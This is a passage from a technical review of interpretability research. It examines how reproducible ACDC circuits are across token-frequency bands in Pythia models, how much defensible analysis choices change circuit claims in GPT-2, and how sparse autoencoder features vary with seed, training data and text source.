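The researchers drew three datasets per condition and ran ACDC on each in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits. They set ACDC's threshold once for each model, on control prompts, so tuning could not create differences between bands. In the table, the strict core is the set of edges found in all five conditions.

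| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 14% |

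Frequency slightly affects which edges ACDC selects. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band share roughly 56 percent of their edges, and two from different bands share roughly 54 percent. Nearly all the variation therefore appears when the researchers draw new prompts from the same band. The differences in edges have little effect on performance, since a circuit did about as well on another draw's test prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

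The strict core is not enough for the task, especially in the largest model. But when the researchers kept every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. (Pythia-70M gets only 30 to 67 percent of the prompts right, so its results are hard to interpret.) This recovery is the study's best evidence for a common mechanism, because one set of edges suffices for both rare and common tokens. Particular bands could still use additional routes.

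The strict core also contains most of the parts that earlier research had linked to copying. According to that research, one type of head records which token came before each token, and a later type, the induction head, uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core contains all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads. Researchers who worked from different samples would therefore probably explain copying in much the same way, even though their lists of edges differed.

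### Signs of specialisation that remain

Bayat Makou and colleagues call differences in edges without matching differences in function "phantom specialization". But circuits did not transfer perfectly between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on prompts from the two more common bands, slightly above the 90.7 percent average of the common bands' own circuits. Circuits from the common bands scored 71.7 percent on rare tokens, about 11 points below the rare bands' own circuits.

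This resembles the one-way transfer between task variants that Rai and colleagues found. Circuit size may explain the asymmetry, since the rare-token circuits in this model have about a fifth more edges. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation, because circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

To test for specialisation more directly, the researchers added the edges specific to one band to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own band.

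The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the reported gain from adding them equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. So the added edges probably included everything outside the strict core. Many of those edges occur in two, three or four conditions, so it is less surprising that they help in several bands.

The small advantage on the edges' own band, 1.6 to 2.9 points, was statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their use of contrast activations, because it vanished when they set activations outside the circuit to zero instead. But with activations set to zero, circuits in the three largest models barely worked, so there was little performance to compare. When they used average activations, the advantage was not significant, but it grew to about 5 to 7 points in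 the three largest models. Frequency could still have a small real effect.

### Swapping activations, and a task with two mechanisms

The interchange tests do not depend on any discovered circuit. The researchers ran a model on a prompt from one band, replaced the entire residual stream at the last position with the one from another band's prompt, and checked whether the model now gave the other prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94 percent of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands were within 0.4 percentage points of those for swaps within a band.

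These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer or one of the last few. By then the residual stream largely contains the answer, so moving it to another prompt moves the answer too, however the model computed it. The swaps show that the models represent the result in the same format for all bands, but give little evidence about whether they compute it the same way.

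As a stronger check, the researchers tested whether the whole procedure can detect two mechanisms when they exist. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token is a cue. With one cue, the model has to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence. With the other, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads damaged only copying and disabling MLPs damaged only recall, so the two rules clearly used different parts of the model.

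The researchers then searched for circuits in these six models as before. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an average index of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect completely separate mechanisms. It is less certain that it would detect partly separate ones in a pretrained model, where any specialisation may be much weaker.

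Frequency did affect when the models' predictions settled, which was 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers for rare tokens and 61 to 72 percent for common ones. The circuits closely reproduced this delay, so processing can differ without a difference in circuit performance.

### Loose evaluation

How faithful a circuit appears depends on which edges the experimenter leaves intact. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry the original activations. In a source-level test, any component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues write that most circuit studies use source-level tests.

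In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core scored about 12 percent accuracy in the edge-level test and 97 percent in the source-level test, a gain of 85 points. In Pythia-70M the gain was 22 points. These figures are for a deliberately incomplete circuit, so a typical published circuit may gain less. But almost any circuit that includes the right components will score well in a source-level test. Two circuits can appear interchangeable because the test restores the edges on which they differ.

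### Why the edges vary

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for the variation: the search is unstable, several minimal circuits are equally valid, or the model itself contains several independent pathways. Their results support the first two. They write that only a targeted test that disables multiple circuits could provide specific evidence for independent pathways. When they disabled each circuit on its own, the model's accuracy fell below 0.5% every time, so the edges outside a circuit could not do the task alone.

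They suggest that ACDC often has to choose between edges that are each dispensable, and that slight differences in the prompts determine which it keeps. To check this, they ranked all edges by EAP-IG score. Between 59 and 84 percent of the edges found in only one condition ranked too low to enter an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, while edges found in all five conditions usually ranked well above the cutoff. This fits Méloux and colleagues' suggestion that circuits may have a stable core and a varying periphery.

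The practical remedy is to repeat the search and keep the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

For subject–verb agreement, they used prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold" and again varied how common the nouns were. Edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, and only Pythia-410M's circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. But the circuits differed about as much within a band as between bands, so there was little apparent specialisation to explain.

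Both tasks are simple, all the models belong to one family, and frequency is a mild change compared with a new sentence structure. The copying test could reliably detect only advantages above 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all prompt positions together, so the study could miss a difference between two bands that use the same edge at different positions. An additional check with EAP-IG also found no consistent advantage on a circuit's own band, but in the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's reached only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy.

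### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale reached a much less reassuring conclusion by varying the analysis on a single task, indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The study combined options for the search objective, the method of replacing activations, the contrast inputs, the evaluation metric, the circuit size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed used to sample prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale preregistered the analyses.

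One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 produced the circuits described earlier, which barely overlap (median pairwise Jaccard index 0.04).

Mahale then measured whether the circuits would lead to the same statement about the model. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim, modelled on the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. In the main version, the claim says whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses give different claims:

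flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of analyses that give a particular claim, the sum runs over all claims, and *N* is the total number of analyses. The flip rate was 73.2 percent. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 percent of the analyses, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5 percent.

These two claims, which Mahale regards as contradictory, may describe circuits of very different sizes. The pool contains 2,492 circuits of 10 edges and 2,067 of 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit of late components could lie inside a 10,000-edge circuit of mostly early components, and each could contain the most important edges for its size. The published counts imply that about 79 percent of all pairs contain circuits of different sizes, which also lowers the Jaccard index.

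When Mahale reduced the claim to whether the circuit lies in early, middle or late layers, leaving out its size, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1 percent. Random circuits of matching sizes had a flip rate of 38.2 percent, so the discovered circuits carry some information about where the behaviour lies, but not much.

Even the 27.1 percent needs careful interpretation, because it combines smaller circuits, whose claims often flipped, with circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which always gave the same claim. The agreement among the large circuits means little, since random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component in GPT-2 small and also always give the same claim. When the claim included size class, the flip rate for circuits of equal size was 27.5 percent overall but about 45 percent for circuits of up to 2,000 edges. Most of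 the pairs in that smaller size range were 10-edge circuits.

Some of the disagreement may also arise because analysts are asking different questions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies how to test it. For instance, replacing activations with zeros can reveal everything the model needs to output a name at all, whereas replacing them with averages over similar prompts reveals what determines which name it outputs. Two analysts who make different choices can both be right. Mahale's result still matters to anyone who reads a claim that doesn't state the test settings.

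### Why the choice of prompts seems to matter so little

To find out which choices drive the disagreement, Mahale held each one fixed in turn and recalculated the flip rate.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement of activations | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Contrast inputs | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
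| Seed (sample of prompts) | 73.1% |

Using the same metric reduces the disagreement between circuits the most, but most of the disagreement remains. Using the same sample of prompts makes almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the bootstrap results, in which resampled prompts gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of only 0.56.

Both can be true partly because they measure different things. A new sample can replace many edges with others of similar importance without moving the bulk of the circuit from early to late layers, so the claim stays the same even though the list of edges changes considerably.

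The table also measures something different from the bootstrap, which changes the sample and holds everything else fixed. Mahale's figure for the seed compares analyses that share a sample but may differ in all the other choices, and those differences are enough to change most claims by themselves. Suppose that every combination of settings and sample gave one of four claims at random. The flip rate would be 75 percent whether or not the analyses shared a sample. Yet an analyst who kept all the settings and drew a new sample would also get a different claim 75 percent of the time. The low figure for the seed therefore shows that a common sample would not bring analysts with different settings into agreement, but it does not show that one analyst's claim would survive a new sample.

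### Whether the circuits do the same thing

Mahale also tested the idea that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. For every pair, the study compared which prompts each circuit got right. The circuits agreed on 60 percent of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.015:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if the circuits made their errors independently. Mahale concludes that the circuits are "functionally uncorrelated" and so are not the equivalent circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues describe.

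This inference is too strong, because Bayat Makou and colleagues also found kappa values near zero. In their models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of prompts, but kappa was close to zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Low kappa therefore cannot by itself explain why one study finds interchangeable circuits and the other does not. Oddly, circuits from the same band had the lower kappa. If the researchers scored each of these circuits on the test prompts from its own draw, kappa would automatically be near zero, because the prompts would be unrelated.

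Kappa is also a poor measure of whether two good circuits share a mechanism. Suppose two circuits each get 90 percent of prompts right. They would agree on 82 percent by chance, so if they agree on 83 percent, kappa is only 0.06. The score then depends entirely on whether they fail on the same few prompts. Two circuits that share the main mechanism could still fail on different prompts because they lack different minor edges.

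Poor circuits cause the opposite problem. In Mahale's study, average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size. A circuit with an accuracy of 0.51 does about as well as guessing between the two names, so its errors will not match those of another such circuit. Their low agreement is not evidence about whether accurate circuits agree.

The two studies disagree about function largely because they compare different sets of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with one threshold per model, and in the models above 70 million parameters every circuit kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and kept any circuit that met the threshold on the chosen metric. Just over half of those circuits were chosen using comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much the behaviour degrades when the circuit is removed. A circuit can score well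 on this metric even if it can't do the task alone. It is quite possible that accurate circuits from one method are interchangeable but circuits from all defensible methods taken together are not.

An experiment to decide the matter would use one model and one task, and vary both the sample of prompts and the settings. It would:

1. keep only circuits of equal size that reproduce most of the model's behaviour in an edge-level test;
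2. run all of them on the same new prompts and compare how strongly each favours the right answer, which says more than whether it is right;
3. check whether the edges that most of the circuits share are enough to do the task;
4. disable one circuit in the full model and see whether another can still do the task without the edges they have in common.

If the circuits respond alike and their shared edges suffice, they are probably versions of one mechanism. If two accurate circuits respond differently, and each still works when the other is disabled, the model has two mechanisms. Running the same tests on a model with two known mechanisms, like the small transformers above, would show how large a difference to expect.

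Mahale has pre-registered a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026. With that version, the two studies would share a model but still not a task.

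## Changing the data that train a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start training from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of changing the data therefore needs to know how much the features differ when only the initial weights change.

### The same data with a different random start

To measure this baseline, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of features had a counterpart in the other run under their strict matching rule. For a dictionary of about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, the share was 42 percent. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35 percent of a typical SAE's features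 appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Some of the features without a counterpart are interpretable. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and a language model using this label could predict fairly accurately which texts activated the feature (a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect). The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A convincing label therefore does not indicate that a second training run would find the same feature.

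Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with more runs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2's layer 7 activations, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. This matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionary is also smaller.

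They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. The shares depend heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
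| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Variance explained is the share of activation variance that the SAE reproduces. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

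In this table, the types that reconstruct activations best are also the least stable, but the two don't change in proportion. JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable features as TopK and explains only 0.8 points less of the variance. The older ReLU design has almost no unstable features but explains nearly 6 points less.

### From 5 million to 500 million activations

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data. They trained four types of SAE (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK) on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The Matryoshka type must also reconstruct activations from nested parts of its dictionary. They trained the reference SAEs on 500 million activations and the others on a random 1, 5 or 10 percent of those (5, 25 or 50 million).

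For two of the SAE types, they report how many features in each smaller run had a strict match in the reference SAE:

| Model and type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
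| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Even with a tenth of the reference data, fewer than half of the features match in every case. The ReLU SAEs are again more stable, and the difference is largest when data are scarce.

The usual measures of quality barely reflect this instability. Loss recovered, for example, measures how well the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. It is 1 if the predictions are as good as with the original activations and 0 if they are as bad as when the activations are set to zero. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features, about 80 of them active per token, loss recovered was 0.979 after training on 5 million activations, 0.985 after 50 million and 0.987 after 500 million. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would conclude that 5 million activations were nearly enough, although very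 few of the features would reappear in an SAE trained on more data.

More data made features more reproducible, but other measures did not improve steadily, and some got worse. One is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate when it should because narrower features activate in its place. The ReLU SAEs on Gemma showed significantly more absorption with 500 million activations than with any smaller amount.

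The small runs learned somewhat similar features despite their low match rates. In the 5-million BatchTopK run on Gemma, the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions was 0.454, far above chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. For Qwen3-8B's BatchTopK SAE at 50 million activations, lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the share of matched features from 18.2 to 49.5 percent. Many features seem to have only partly converged on a similar direction.

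A half-finished match can still have a very different meaning. Ghosh and colleagues compared the automatically generated descriptions of three pairs of features, one from a 5-million ReLU SAE and one from the 500-million reference:

| Average cosine similarity | Feature in the small run | Matched feature in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | The word "average" and nearby mathematical or statistical expressions | Mathematical formatting, LaTeX code and expressions |
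| 0.4 to 0.6 | Medical topics, particularly cancer, diseases and research | Mathematical expressions, code snippets, symbols or lists |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | Comparative adjectives and adverbs | Comparative adjectives and adverbs |

Only the closely aligned pair has matching descriptions. The medical pair's descriptions agree even less than those of the first pair, whose directions are nearly unrelated. Three selected examples cannot establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to carry a label over from one SAE to another based on a moderate cosine similarity.

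### Whether data or seed causes the difference

Ghosh and colleagues do not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed, because they compare each small run with a single reference trained on 500 million activations and report no second reference with a different seed. If two such references shared only 35 percent of their features, the 28.9 percent reached with 50 million activations would be close to the highest overlap one could expect. If they shared 90 percent, most of the gap would come from the smaller amount of data.

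The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three pairs above, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). Training does not sort features, so these matches would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated, given that each dictionary has at least 16,384 features. If the runs did share starting weights, the comparison would isolate the effect of the data, but researchers who used different seeds would probably find even fewer matches than the table shows.

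It is also unclear whether the smaller runs involved less training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of optimisation steps and used each selected activation once. With their batches of 2,048, using each activation once takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. The two statements therefore conflict unless the small runs used much smaller batches. If the small runs took fewer steps, some of the apparent effect of data could come from shorter training.

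Gerasimov and colleagues tested more cleanly whether longer training on more data removes seed dependence. They trained sets of SAEs with different seeds on 10 million to 10 billion tokens of text, and compared only SAEs trained on the same amount. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 percent. The share of stable features was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens. Longer training on more data therefore reduced seed dependence in this setting but did not remove it, even at 20 times the largest amount that Ghosh and colleagues used.

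Fully separating the effect of the seed from the effect of the data would require four SAEs, one for each combination of two independent text samples and two seeds. Pairs that share a sample would show the effect of the seed, pairs that share a seed would show the effect of the data, and pairs that share neither would show how much the SAEs of two independent research groups could be expected to differ.

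### Random or diverse activations

Choosing training data carefully might help when data are limited. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from all those already selected. Farthest-point sampling covers unusual regions well but changes the distribution of activations. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the average vector length by 29 percent relative to the full stream when selecting 5 million activations, and by 19 percent when selecting 50 million. Random selection left the average length unchanged.

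Random selection gave better reconstruction, but diverse selection gave features with more accurate descriptions in 79 percent of the comparisons. With 50 million activations and the same BatchTopK design on Gemma as above, random selection had a loss recovered of 0.985 and a description score of 0.835, compared with 0.979 and 0.853 for diverse selection.

Part of this trade-off may come from sparsity. On ordinary text, the SAE trained on diverse activations had 58 active features per token, compared with 80 for the other SAE. This is probably because BatchTopK sets its activation threshold during training, and activations with larger norms push the threshold up. Sparser SAEs also tend to get better description scores. Among the ReLU SAEs trained on 50 million random activations, the score rose from 0.715 with about 1,350 active features to 0.826 with 85. A fair comparison of the two selection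 methods would have to match the number of active features.

Ghosh and colleagues do not report match rates separately for each selection method, so their experiment does not show whether a diverse sample makes features more or less reproducible.

### Which condition of the theorem fails

The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues promises that SAEs trained on partial and on full data will end up with the same features, given its four conditions: a common objective, accurate sample averages, successful training and a single best dictionary. The proof is short and shows where things can go wrong. For either SAE,

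loss above the optimum ≤ 2*a* + η

Here *a* is the largest gap, for any dictionary, between its loss on the sample and its loss over all activations, and η is how far the trained dictionary's loss on its sample is above the lowest possible. If there is a single best dictionary, any noticeably different dictionary has a loss at least Δ above the optimum, for some positive Δ. So once 2*a* + η falls below Δ, both SAEs must be close to the best dictionary, and therefore to each other.

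More data is certain to shrink only *a*, and the seed experiments suggest that the instability comes from η and Δ. Paulo and Belrose used the same data and objective for every run, so neither sampling error nor a difference in objective can explain why their SAEs disagree. Either training stopped at different imperfect solutions, or several dictionaries were about equally good.

Paulo and Belrose favour imperfect training as the explanation. They point out that the loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve) and that different starting points can lead to different optima. Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence, discussed below, that several dictionaries can be equally good, which is compatible with imperfect training.

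Farthest-point sampling also violates the condition that the SAEs share a training objective, because it gives unusual activations more weight than they have in the full stream. An SAE trained on such a sample could therefore learn different features from one trained on the full stream, no matter how much data it had.

### Text from a different source

There is less reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to learn the same features when the source of its training data changes than when only the amount changes. Its dictionary has a limited number of features, so a concept that is common in one collection of text may be too rare in another to be represented.

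In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU SAEs on activations from a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using web text from the Pile for one and chat conversations for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. They then compared how well the SAEs reconstructed the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activation on harmful requests and its average activation on harmless ones. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

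The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat data with the base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on web text with the chat model. The chat model had a refusal direction, so the missing feature was a limitation of the web-text SAE. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare on the web for an SAE to learn a feature for them. They trained only one SAE for each combination, so they could not check the effect of the seed, but a ratio of more than 32 to 1 is hard to attribute to chance.

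Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, proposed that text unlike anything the model has learned also makes SAEs depend more on the seed, because it produces odd activations from which the SAE learns spurious features. They therefore had each model generate the text for training its SAEs, about 100 million tokens for most models, starting from only the beginning-of-text token. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each collection of text and counted the features the two shared, matching decoder directions one-to-one with a cutoff of 0.7.

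Compared with collections of instructions and answers, the model's own text did better, though not always by much:

| Training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Text from the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct instructions | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN instructions | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Compared with web text, the advantage disappeared:

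| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

In four of the five models, the SAEs trained on the model's own text were the least stable of the three. Cho and colleagues attribute this to web text being diverse enough to cover what the models know. That is plausible, but it weakens their original idea that the text closest to the model's own distribution should give the most stable features. The variety of the text may matter more than its closeness to that distribution. Each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, so differences of a point or less mean little. The choice of model had a far larger effect than the choice of text, with shares from 9 to 58 percent in the second table.

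These figures measure how much two SAEs agree when they are trained on the same source. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested whether SAEs trained on different sources learn the same features. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections. One was a full collection of 90 million texts. Two came from splitting its sources into those based on Wikipedia and the rest, and two from splitting the sources at random. Between 26 and 59 percent of the features in one SAE had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. In comparison, at most 15 percent of the directions found by principal component analysis matched, and usually about 1 percent. This standard method finds the directions in which data vary most.

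Peng and colleagues present this as evidence against the common view that SAE features are unstable. Yet their range includes the 30 and 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose considered low, and their matching rule is less strict because it ignores the encoder. The two groups disagree mainly about what to compare the numbers with. Sharing a third of features is a poor result if an SAE should list everything the model represents, but a good one compared with a method whose directions hardly ever recur. Some of the pairs also overlap in their data, since the full collection contains most of the text in the others. The main comparison has no baseline with the same text and different seeds, which would show how many of the missing matches are due to the change of text.

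### Two sets of features for one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in their 96 SAEs were active less often than the stable ones, on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent. Descriptions of the unstable features mostly concerned spelling, such as 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', while stable features more often had descriptions such as 'the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions'. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

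The unstable features also contributed little. Switching off stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, but switching off four times as many more than makes up for that difference.

The directions of unstable features have a pattern, which suggests that the features are not just noise. Together, the unstable features of one run occupy fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable features. Their individual directions change from run to run, but the space they span stays roughly the same.

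A plane shows how this can happen. Suppose that part of the model's activity varies in two dimensions, and that an SAE has three features to describe it. It needs at least three, because its coefficients cannot be negative. One run learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Strictly speaking, a basis of a plane has only two directions, but these are in effect two bases of the same plane. Each can represent every point in it:

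| Activation of length 1 at | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 × (0°) | 1.00 × (60°) + 1.00 × (300°) |
| 30° | 1.15 × (0°) + 0.58 × (120°) | 1.15 × (60°) + 0.58 × (300°) |
| 60° | 1.00 × (0°) + 1.00 × (120°) | 1.00 × (60°) |

The highest cosine between any feature of the first run and any feature of the second is cos 60° = 0.5, so no features match at the usual cutoff of 0.7. But if the activations are spread evenly around the circle, the two dictionaries are equally accurate and equally sparse on average. Which one the SAE learns depends on its random start, and more data from the same source would not change this. This violates the theorem's condition that only one dictionary is best, and it resembles the small networks in which several circuits each reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

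Data from another source could break the tie. If most activations lay near 0°, 120° and 240°, the first dictionary would usually need one feature to represent each activation and the second would need two, so the sparsity penalty would favour the first. Changing the text can therefore replace all three features even when the model and the plane stay the same.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism is therefore enough to produce instability, though the researchers note that it need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

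The region in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the features use, is 59 to 65 percent of the model's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. For stable features, the figure is about 80 percent. A random subspace the size of the region would capture about 60 percent of any given direction on average, so high capture alone doesn't show that two runs share a space. The evidence for a shared space is that one run's subspace captures another run's features nearly as well as its own.

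### Whether there is one true dictionary

Peng and colleagues defend the opposite picture, in which a model has one true set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that each activation is a sum of a small number of atoms, at most *K* at a time, and prove that under certain conditions no equally economical dictionary can describe the activations exactly. They then ask what an SAE will learn if it has room for only *m* features, fewer than the number of atoms. Their answer is that it will recover any atom *i* for which

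*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of texts in which the atom is active, *T*(*m*) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant. Common atoms should thus appear in every sufficiently good SAE. SAEs trained on different text should agree on the atoms that are common in both, and disagree about rare ones. This fits the greater stability of frequently active features in GPT-2, and it could explain why web text gave no clean refusal feature.

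The guarantee is weak, however. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of *m*. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is about 128 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms.

The theory also excludes the plane by assumption, because it requires that no small group of atoms comes close to cancelling out, and the directions at 0°, 120° and 240° add up to zero. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether a model's real features ever share a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Both may be right about different features, since common concepts may have their own directions while rare spelling patterns share too few dimensions to be kept apart. Repeating the 96-seed experiment on the embedding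 models would show whether their unmatched features also share a subspace.

### Remedies

Researchers have tested the following remedies mainly by changing the seed or the order of the data. A method that makes SAEs agree across seeds could still produce different features when the training text changes.

The most direct remedy is to pool features across several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On other tests, the average description score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but a score for removing a misleading cue without harming other information fell from 0.269 to 0.258.

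The new dictionary contained far fewer unstable features, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough. The researchers show this improvement only in plots, and some of it follows from their selection method, because they chose features that reappeared. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them. During the brief training, some of the selected features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling also multiplies the training compute by the number of source SAEs.

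Archetypal SAEs, the proposal by Fel and colleagues from 2025, restrict the dictionary instead. Each feature is a weighted average of fixed reference points:

*D* = *WC*

The rows of *C* are typical activations, found by clustering the activations and taking the centre of each cluster. The weights in each row of *W* are non-negative and add up to 1. A relaxed version lets each feature move a limited distance from this weighted average. Brzozowski and Chung found that the reported stability came from giving every run the same starting dictionary. The original comparison changed the order of the data, whereas Paulo and Belrose kept the order fixed and changed the starting point, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the archetypal design on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

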